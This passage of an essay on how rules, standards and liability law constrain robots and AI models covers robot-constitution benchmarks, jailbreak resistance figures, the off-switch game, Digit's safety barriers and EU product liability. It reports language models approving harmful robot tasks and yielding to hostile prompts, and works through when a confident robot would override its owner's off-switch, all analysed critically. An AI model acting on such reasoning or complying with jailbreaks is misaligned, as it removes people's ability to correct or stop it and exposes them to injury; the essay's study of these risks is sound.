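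Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. This seems a serious weakness in a document built on values. Almost everybody agrees with honesty and care, but people disagree about what to do when the two conflict. Asimov's mind-reading robot faced that conflict and chose comfort over truth. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the opposite and that its models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

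### Training on a text and enforcing a rule

A robot's controller enforces a speed cap by comparing each commanded speed with a stored limit and reducing any that exceeds it, whatever the rest of the software has decided. Most of OpenAI's Model Spec is not enforced this way. OpenAI trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers to make the behaviour the Spec describes more likely. When the model later answers a user, there may be no program that checks the answer against the Spec and blocks it if it breaks a rule. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read.

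OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation that users will create. And a model may produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The last is the most worrying, because tests that resemble the training would not reveal it. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios to track the gap and thinks its models have improved, but Constantin reports that in October the company still said they did not fully reflect the Spec.

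Robot developers sometimes write a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, and have a language model check each proposed action against it before the robot moves. This is closer to enforcement than training alone is, because the check refers to the rules themselves. But the language model is also trained, and it can misinterpret a rule or the robot's surroundings.

### Tests on robots run by language models

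A force limit can't stop a robot from mixing two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas. Preventing that requires *semantic safety*, which depends on knowing what things are and what they do. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV, a large set of tests for it. The researchers generated dangerous situations from real images and hospital injury reports, and asked models whether particular actions were acceptable. They also had a program write and amend constitutions. With the best of these, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with one written by people.

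*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar method to fiction. It collects decisions that robots and AI systems face in 824 films, novels and other works, generates alternatives, and compares models' choices with people's votes.

| What the researchers compared with people's votes | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Decisions the fictional machines made | 21.2% |
| Model without a constitution | 79.4% |
| Model with a generated constitution | 95.8% |
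| Model under a hostile prompt, without a constitution | 23.3% |
| Model under a hostile prompt, with a constitution | 92.3% |

The constitution helped most when someone was trying to make the model behave badly. However, the tests used written questions, and a model that answers correctly in text may still fail to recognise the same situation through a robot's camera.

Models have done worse on direct requests. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several language models whether a robot should carry out various tasks, some harmful or illegal (*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2025). Every model accepted at least one task that could do serious harm, and some approved of taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. A model may treat this as just moving an object, though it can leave someone stranded. The models in that study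 are several generations old.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new robot model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. On the same day the company released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public benchmark of how well the models that control robots resist attempts to persuade them to ignore their safeguards. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

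If this means that one attempt in 200 succeeds, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one may resist others like it, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. A score of 99.5% is a great improvement on models that accept harmful requests outright, but it describes a particular set of attacks, and people will go on inventing new ones.

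Resistance to attack is also different from competence. EconoTimes reports that the robot system picked and packed parts successfully 96% of the time in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz. Presumably nobody was trying to mislead it when it failed the other 4% of the time.

### The off-switch game

Asimov's Third Law gives a robot a reason to avoid destruction. A machine with almost any goal has a similar reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Developers can try to train this tendency away. Mowshowitz welcomes a new section of the Model Spec in which OpenAI asks its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) looks for conditions under which a machine would have its own incentive to let people switch it off.

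The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's sole aim is to get the person the best result.

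A rational person allows the action when its value to them, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for the person's decision therefore has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot decides without asking, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because the person blocks only the bad cases.

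Suppose a home robot is clearing a cupboard and finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone, which would make throwing them away worth 10 to her. There is a 40% chance that she treasures them, which would make it worth −8. Then:

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- switching itself off is worth 0
- waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

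Waiting gains 3.2, which equals the expected loss from throwing away letters she treasures. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about the letters and has no reason to stop her.

The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e,

which falls below 2.8 once e exceeds about 35%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate:

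| Robot's confidence that she wants the letters gone | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

When the robot is 95% confident, it should overrule an owner who is wrong more than about one time in 25. It should also stop asking her if each interruption leaves her worse off by more than 0.4, even if she is never wrong.

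This would be reasonable if the robot's confidence were justified. But a robot that is wrongly certain she wants the letters gone sees no benefit in waiting, and that is when she most needs the switch. The argument protects people only if designers make the machine suitably uncertain about what people want, and it stays that way as it learns. It also assumes that the machine has no aim except serving the person, and that she knows what it is about to do. Nobody can yet confirm that a large language model has no other aim.

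In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model may help users reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Unlike the robot in the game, a model that followed this rule would defer even when it was confident. This looks safer but is less elegant, because the model defers only as far as it has been trained to.

### Can a rule bind if nobody can certify it?

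A rule can constrain a machine even if nobody has certified it. *SciFi-Benchmark* comes close to testing this directly. It found that removing the constitution made models' choices much worse, at least in hypothetical cases. Jailbreaking is further evidence, because people would not work so hard to get around refusals that weren't keeping them from something they wanted.

A certificate matters when someone wants to rely on the rule instead of another protection. A factory owner can let people work beside a force-limited arm because engineers can calculate how hard it will hit them. It would be reckless to take down the fence around a humanoid just because its language model nearly always refuses to hit people. So the fence stays, and the rule adds little protection against bodily injury in factories.

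Companion chatbots, by contrast, have no fence around them, and the harm lies in what they choose to say. Companies add filters and monitoring, but the model's trained behaviour is probably the main built-in limit, even though nobody can state its failure rate. Agents fall in between, because their owners can restrict which systems they reach, and that restriction holds whatever the agent decides.

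Clarke's conclusion that rules can't reliably constrain robots depends on what we mean by "reliably". Rules in a trained model can prevent a great deal of harm, but they are far less reliable than an ordinary emergency stop. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the stop partly because switches wear out independently. Copies of a language model share their weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats the rules in one robot may defeat them in thousands of others on the same day.

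Rules built into the machine's choices matter most for humanoids in homes, which can't be fenced off from people. Makers can fit weak motors so that a bad decision does less damage, but a weak robot can still turn on a gas stove or give a child a bottle of pills.

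## Product regulation and workplace safety rules

Product regulation applies to makers before they sell a machine. Workplace law requires employers to deal with the machine's dangers before staff work near it. Both can work without a victim, a lawsuit or a defendant who can pay damages.

Product regulation usually has several stages. Lawmakers set general requirements, for example that a robot's moving parts must not injure people. Technical committees then write standards that turn these requirements into numbers and tests, such as ISO's limits on the force a robot may apply to each part of the body. In conformity assessment, the maker shows that the product meets the requirements, through its own tests or an assessment by an outside organization. After the product goes on sale, market surveillance authorities inspect samples and follow up complaints. If they find a serious danger, they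 can make the company repair, withdraw or recall the product.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, so a maker is free to ignore its standards, but doing so is often expensive. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker that uses another method has to show for itself that its machine meets those requirements. In the United States, inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that employers knew about a hazard.

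Even when the law doesn't require a standard, customers can make it binding by writing it into the contract, and insurers can enforce it by charging more for a machine that doesn't meet it. Courts may treat a breach as a sign of carelessness, and under the EU's new liability directive they presume that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* advertises that a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, approved the company's humanoid, Digit, on a customer's production line. The company presumably advertises this because buyers care about it.

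These pressures are much stronger in a warehouse than in a home. A warehouse operator's safety department, insurer and lawyers may all ask for the same document, but a family buying a robot has no one to request it on their behalf.

### Rules by place of use

| Where the robot works | Main law | Standard closest to a legged robot | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or warehouse, EU | Machinery Directive, then the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | ISO 25785-1, in draft | Maker, before sale |
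| Factory or warehouse, US | General duty clause | ISO 25785-1, in draft | Employer |
| Home, EU | The same machinery law, with general product safety law | ISO 13482, under revision | Maker, before sale |
| Home, US | Consumer Product Safety Act | ISO 13482, voluntary | Maker, often only once a defect appears |
| China | General product and safety law | National humanoid framework of 2026 | Depends on the setting |

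The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 covers humanoid robots sold to factories or households. Most makers may assess their own machines, but an outside body must assess a few types, including those whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This could plausibly include a robot that uses a trained network to avoid hitting people, although its maker could argue that a network that stops learning before sale is no longer evolving.

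The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, control of training data and human oversight. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Act and the machinery rules overlap in a confusing way. In June 2026 the Council of the EU approved postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, they can influence a robot only if its maker prepares for them early.

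American workplace law has no specific standard for robots. OSHA relies on general rules, such as the one on cutting off a machine's energy during repairs, and on the general duty clause of a 1970 statute, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Recognition should be easy to prove for a walking robot, because makers write openly about the danger of falls. The fines are small for a large company. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

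The committee drafting ISO 25785-1 intends it to fill the gap for legged robots in industry. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which may fall over without power. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, a falling robot can hit someone, drop its load, or damage its lithium battery and start a fire. In mid-2026 the document was still a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. A second part, on how to install these robots for a particular job, had not yet appeared. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records that European committees began preparing a parallel European version in January 2026. The European version may eventually matter more than the ISO text, since a European standard can gain the legal presumption described above.

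The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It therefore does not apply to a hotel lobby, a street show or a kitchen.

The nearest standard for home robots is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the revision now moving towards approval. Under the revision, makers are to identify hazards, assess risks and consider how people will use the robot, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods for hazards that arise as people and robots react to each other. In Lee's central example, a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot sees and does next. If an old man freezes when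 a robot approaches, a robot that predicts he will step aside may respond wrongly.

Lee also complains that the standard has no enforcement mechanism, but no ISO standard has one, and enforcement comes from the laws that refer to it. The missing tests are a more serious fault, because without them two makers can write equally thorough risk assessments for robots that differ greatly in safety, and a regulator would struggle to tell which robot was safer.

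In the United States, companies don't need approval before selling most consumer products, so a home humanoid can reach buyers before anyone outside the company has tested it. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can then seek a recall. The commission may write mandatory standards, but it must rely on a voluntary standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and most makers would follow it.

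China was the first to set standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026 its industry ministry released a framework called HEIS, which more than 120 institutes, companies and users had helped to draw up. Its six parts cover terminology, computing, components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications. According to Robot Today, HEIS grades a robot's intelligence on five levels, and the grade stays the same wherever the robot is used, while American standards assess a robot together with its task and workplace. The American approach seems better suited to preventing injuries, because a factory owner can learn little from an intelligence grade about how hard a robot would hit the floor if it fell, or who would be standing there.

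### Digit behind its barriers

The best evidence that these rules change what humanoids do comes from Digit, a two-legged robot that moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's safety features developed. The company began as a small research team, for which safety was "far from a priority". Its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new danger.

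Next, the engineers added an onboard safety controller to intervene if the main computer made an error. They also added a category 1 stop and gave customers' staff a hand-held control. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the controller's safety functions meet performance level d, the second highest of five grades, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility still did not think this was enough to protect people nearby. Every Digit it has deployed in the field works behind physical barriers.

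The barriers are costly. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, who says that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he means feet, the cells alone would take up

150 × 10 × 20 = 30,000 square feet,

or about 2,800 square metres. At an illustrative rent of $10 per square foot a year, this is $300,000 a year, or $2,000 per robot, which a useful robot could easily earn. So the rent probably isn't the main cost. A robot behind a wall can't take over work that people do in the aisles, and it gets in the way of everything that has to pass.

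Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, aiming to remove the walls that separate robots from people. The company calls its aim cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. Its sensors and AI software detect people nearby, and it then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

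Sitting down is a sensible response because a seated robot cannot fall far. It gives Digit something close to the safe state that a standing biped lacks. But Digit still depends on its motors and balancing software while it lowers itself.

It also has a long way to fall if this goes wrong. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, gives its weight as 284 pounds, or 129 kg, and its height as nearly six feet. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about

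129 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1,140 joules,

roughly five times as much as a fall by the small Unitree G1. Agility is taking the fence away from a robot that can do far more damage than the one Siemens put behind a light curtain.

Nobody appears to have certified Digit 5 for this yet. In June 2026 NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for the robot's human detection, described checks of its software, AI and cybersecurity that would come before "final third-party certification". In November, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) still described Digit 5 as under development. Koetsier reports that early customers will get it in mid-2027 and others late that year. The approval Agility advertises covered an earlier Digit on a particular production line, so it is little evidence of the safety of a new robot in an open aisle.

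Agility's experience in the field doesn't settle the matter either. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if they never hurt anyone, the usual statistical rule for zero events (three divided by the number of hours) only lets us say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / 65,000 ≈ 1 injury in 22,000 hours.

A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate that many operating hours in about a week. Those hours were also spent behind barriers, where a robot could fall without hitting anyone.

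Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that a separate company, FORT Robotics, will supply Agility with more safeguards: a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems that warn a robot about people its own sensors cannot see. The warnings should help at blind corners, where even a perfect sensor on the robot would detect someone too late.

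### Who put up the fence

Digit shows most of the signs we would expect of a binding constraint. Agility has put years and a lot of engineering into removing the barriers, and its customers seem to want them gone. The company's 2025 revenue, from robots that worked behind barriers, was about $1.8 million. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) reports more than $300 million of orders for the next generation. These orders are conditional, and Digit 5 can also lift 50 pounds instead of 35 and recharge in nine minutes, so the barriers can't explain the whole difference, but they probably explain some of it.

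Agility rejects the idea that safety is a constraint and describes each safety milestone as a door that opens. This is nearly the same claim in more positive terms, since it implies that the door was shut until the milestone was reached.

It is hard to show that regulation put Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, behind a fence. No American law requires a fence around a humanoid. Claims Journal writes that earlier Digits "were required to operate behind physical safety barriers", and The Robot Report links Agility's work on cooperative safety to the standards for OSHA-regulated workplaces. But OSHA's fines are too small to explain the fence by themselves, and a warehouse owner has other reasons to keep a heavy, unstable machine away from staff. Injuries to workers are expensive, and an accident with a humanoid would make the news.

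The general duty clause matters mostly because it supports the private pressures that keep fences around robots. If Congress repealed it and everything else stayed the same, Amazon and Toyota would probably keep their fences for now, because their safety departments and insurers would still ask for them. But over several years, standards committees would have less reason to finish their work, insurers would have less to refer to, and a cheaper competitor might offer robots without fences to less careful employers. Some of those employers would accept, and some of their workers would get hurt.

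### The same robot without a fence

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot performing a kung-fu routine among visitors to a botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes footage, shared by NBC News, in which the robot throws a few punches in front of children and adults, then turns and raises its leg for a kick. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy bent over in pain but was not seriously injured, that his parents went to the police, and that critics faulted the venue for not apologising. Hong Kong's legislature discussed rules for such robots soon afterwards.

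Kowal (2026), in the Polish report *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes a robot performing a programmed sequence of moves and a child standing in the wrong place. The entry in AI Incident Database's *Robotics* notes that nobody has established the exact cause, but this is the most likely explanation, and the word "attack" in the headline is misleading. The entry also notes the lack of clear barriers and says the robot was probably a Unitree G1. Kowal mentions a similar accident in March, when a humanoid hit a child in the face during a dance.

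Siemens put a G1 behind a light curtain to move a small cube. In Urumqi, the same model, or one very like it, did high kicks within reach of children. The robot's body can't explain why only one operator kept people out. This is far from a controlled experiment, since the operators, countries and purposes differ, and Siemens sells safety equipment. Still, it suggests that the setting determines how carefully people use a humanoid.

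The accident would also have been very cheap to prevent. A robot 1.3 metres tall can't kick anyone standing two metres away, so a rope would have been enough if the robot stayed in place. Some commentators asked for such buffer zones. A rule requiring one would have changed what happened that day, but the new national framework, HEIS, evidently did not. The ministry had released HEIS three months earlier, and Unitree had helped draw it up. It calls for machines in public spaces to give priority to humans, but a framework like this has little effect until somebody turns it into a specific duty for the people who run shows and checks that they follow it.

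### Deaths inside the fence

The American record suggests that weak rules are not the main cause of deadly robot accidents, since most of the deaths did not happen in places like Urumqi. NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year, in a country where some 5,000 people a year die from injuries at work. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and many of the victims were doing maintenance.

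An OSHA file from 2018, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, describes the death of a 63-year-old employee who had entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor. The employee asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair, then watched the three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third cycle, the employee stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull.

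The fence was working in this case, but the person doing the repair had to be inside it, and wanted to see the robot move to check the repair. Employers must normally cut off a machine's energy during repairs, and industrial robots have a slow mode for work inside the cell, limited to 250 millimetres per second. But a robot can't move with its energy cut off, and some faults only show up at full speed. People therefore face a constant temptation to work without these protections just when they are closest to the machine.

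It would be a mistake to conclude from these deaths that fences don't work. Nearly all the robots of that period stood in cells, so nearly all the deaths had to involve robots in cells. What matters is the risk per hour. Suppose that workers spend 0.5% of their time near a robot inside the fence, and that 80% of the deaths happen there. The hourly risk inside is then

(0.80 / 0.005) / (0.20 / 0.995) ≈ 800

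times the risk outside. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give a large ratio. The record fits the view that barriers prevent most deaths and that the remaining ones happen when people cross them.

For the same reason, the lack of many recorded deaths at robot shows and in homes is weak evidence of how safe those places are, because few humanoids have worked there, and not for long. The 41 deaths are also a poor guide to how dangerous humanoids are in general, because companies had hardly begun to use them by 2017.

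The record suggests a problem for Digit 5. An open warehouse has no cell to separate people from the robot, so everyone who walks past is in the position of the technician inside the cell, protected by software instead of a wall. Somebody will also have to approach the robot when it has broken down or fallen, and its detector may not be working then.

### Rules that come late, from makers, for factories

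There is a good case that regulation is the main limit on the harm humanoids can do in factories, if we count the standards and contracts that have developed around the law. The case is much weaker elsewhere, and critics raise several objections even to the factory rules.

Safety standards arrive late. The 2025 American standard for industrial robots grew from 162 pages to 403 and treats hacking as a safety risk for the first time, but it doesn't deal with robots that fall over. Aaron Prather, who led a study group of more than 60 people on humanoid standards, expected in September 2025 that finished standards would take another 18 to 36 months, which means between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, concluded that companies could not safely put humanoids among people before then.

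A late safety standard can delay robots in factories, where customers want to see one, but not in homes, where few buyers ask. Oitzman thought the factory delay would relieve the pressure to rush. 1X was already shipping its home humanoid while Agility was still preparing to let a robot work outside its cell in a warehouse staffed by trained adults. Digit 5 may also reach its first customers before ISO 25785-1 is final, in which case certifiers will have to rely on more general standards for electronic safety systems.

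Perlo and colleagues add that current rules for robots are ill-suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning, because safety tests assume that the tested machine is the one people will use. A software update can change a humanoid's behaviour overnight. Agility accepts part of this point and wants standards for AI in safety functions to require measured failure rates, as well as monitoring after deployment in case the software performs worse than in tests.

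Critics also object that makers write the rules. Agility Robotics proposed the new ISO standard, and experts from Agility and Boston Dynamics, another maker of legged robots, help lead the group drafting it. In testimony to the US Senate, Agility argued for industry-led standards, starting with controlled workplaces. A good reason for this arrangement is that few people outside these companies have seen hundreds of humanoids fall. But a company that has already paid for expensive safety systems gains if its rivals have to buy them too, and it will prefer requirements that its own robot can meet.

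This does not necessarily make the rules too weak, since an established maker may want them stricter than a neutral expert would, to keep out cheap competitors. The greater danger is probably what the committees leave out. Lee points out that old people, the main intended users of many care robots, have no systematic place in the groups revising ISO 13482, so nobody is there to ask whose way of walking the robot should treat as normal. Factory workers have an employer with a legal duty to protect them, but in a home the buyer, who is often the person at risk or that person's son or daughter, has to judge the robot from the maker's description.

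## Who pays when a machine causes harm

When a machine hurts someone, liability law determines who has to pay. For now that is always a person or a company, because courts cannot make a machine pay.

Suppose a family owns a home robot that carries laundry. The maker sends it a software update that makes it walk faster. The next day the robot comes round a corner with a full basket, walks into a six-year-old visitor and breaks her arm. Her parents could claim against several parties, and would have to prove something different against each.

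| Route | Who pays | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, such as the robot's owner | Carelessness, and that it caused the injury |
| Employer's liability | A firm whose employee was careless | The employee's carelessness while at work |
| Workers' compensation | The employer or its insurer, to employees only | That the injury arose from the work |
| Product liability | The maker, and often the seller | A defect, and that it caused the injury |

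### Owners and employers

To win a negligence claim against the robot's owners, the child's parents must show that the owners owed her a duty of care, that they took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this caused her injury. The second point is the hardest to show, because the owners were asleep when the update arrived and a reasonable person can't inspect a robot's software. The claim would be much stronger if the maker had told owners to keep children away for a day, or if the robot had walked into the dog that morning and nobody had switched it off. As robots improve and do more by themselves, owners have fewer chances to be careless, so negligence claims against them become harder to win.

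The parents could also accuse the maker of negligence, but they would have to show that its engineers tested the update less carefully than a reasonable company would, and the maker holds most of the evidence.

If the robot belonged to a cleaning firm, and an employee sent it down the corridor without looking, the firm would have to pay for the employee's carelessness even if its managers had done everything right. This rule applies only when an employee was careless. If the firm sends the robot out alone, there may be no careless employee, since a robot can't be negligent in law. The parents then have to show that a manager was careless or the robot was defective. A firm that replaces a clumsy cleaner with an equally clumsy robot may therefore owe less for the same accident. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed to close this loophole by making firms liable for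 such machines much as they are for employees.

Workers' compensation would not help the child, but it might help her nanny if the robot had hit the nanny instead. In the United States, an employee covered by the scheme typically gets medical costs and about two-thirds of lost wages without proving that anyone was at fault. In return, she gets nothing for pain and generally can't sue her employer. She can still sue the robot's maker, and she has a reason to because her benefits don't cover all her losses. Workers hurt by factory robots are in the same position.

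### American tests for a defect

Product liability is usually strict, which means that the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect no matter how careful the maker was. American courts distinguish three kinds of defect: a defective design, an inadequate warning, and a manufacturing defect, where one unit differs from its design. If the update had been corrupted on its way to this one robot, that would be a manufacturing defect, and the parents would have an easy case. But the robot worked as its maker intended, so they have to show that the design or the warnings were defective.

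Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California lets victims use either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

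Few people have lived with a home robot, so it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of one. A juror may expect a robot with a face and a voice to notice a child as readily as an adult would. A test based on consumer expectations may therefore be stricter for the maker of a humanoid than for the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into people equally hard. This seems fair if the maker encouraged that expectation, but less so otherwise.

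The risk-utility test is easier to apply when a programmer has written the behaviour down. Suppose 100,000 robots received the update, and a rule that slows them near children would prevent 20 broken arms a year, at $40,000 each. The rule would cost each owner $3 a year in lost time. Then

- benefit of the rule: 20 × $40,000 = $800,000
- cost of the rule: 100,000 × $3 = $300,000

and the design without the rule fails the test. If the rule prevented only five injuries, the benefit would be $200,000 and the design would pass.

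A robot that has learned to walk may contain no such rule. Its behaviour comes from a trained network, and the alternative design is a network trained differently, which will also behave differently in other situations. Suppose the retrained network spares the 20 children but hesitates in doorways, so that 12 more old people a year trip over the robot, at a cost of $50,000 each. The net benefit falls to $800,000 − $600,000 = $200,000, and the original design passes. The parents' experts would have to train the second network and test it in many kinds of home to discover this, and that could easily cost more than a court would award for a broken arm.

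A single accident is also poor evidence that a learned design is defective. Even a very good network sometimes fails, so any defect lies in how often it fails, and the victim has seen only one failure.

The update makes the parents' job easier than usual, because the previous version of the software is a ready-made alternative design, which the victim of a robot's first version lacks. If the robot kept its camera images, experts can run both versions on them and see whether the old one would have stopped. American courts can order the maker to hand over the software and the images.

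### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with several of these difficulties. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and victims do not have to come up with an alternative design.

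Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs a robot or stands alone, and even if a company gives it away as part of its business. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. Judges must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect came from an update under the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of the laundry robot therefore can't escape liability for such a defect by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

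The child's parents would first have to present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence, such as test results for the update, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective. It would also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. A visit from a child is foreseeable, but the maker might dispute that walking too fast is a malfunction.

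If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the parents need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

The parents can sue the robot's maker and the maker of a defective component, which could be the company that wrote the software. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can sue the warehouse company that dispatched the robot. A shop, and in some cases an online marketplace, becomes liable if it fails to name a supplier within a month. The owners' carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the child, and the maker's terms of sale can't limit its liability to her.

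Under the EU directive, victims can claim for death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm, the last of which matters for companion chatbots. They can also claim for damaged property, unless it was used only for professional purposes, and for lost data not used professionally. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not covered. This leaves out much of the harm that agents do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable under the directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

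The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. The law firm Covington counted three of the 27 member states that had adopted theirs by 17 August 2026 (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight more that had published bills, including Germany and the Netherlands. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so the child's rights could depend on which country she was visiting.

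They may also depend on when the family bought the robot. The old law still covers products already on the market, but according to Gibson Dunn, a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new law. Under the directive's definition, an update is substantial if it makes the robot more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment. Product safety rules can set a different threshold.

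The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help victims who sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act sets obligations for companies, but it does not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation. Its critics therefore have a point, although the new product liability directive covers many of the injuries they mention.

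The withdrawal matters more for harm that happens before a product goes on sale. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. A developer can escape liability under the directive by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computers during an internal test might well use that defence. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

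### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the owner of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned from its surroundings. If it then hurts someone, Matthias argued, it would be unjust to blame either of them, and the machine can't bear the blame itself.

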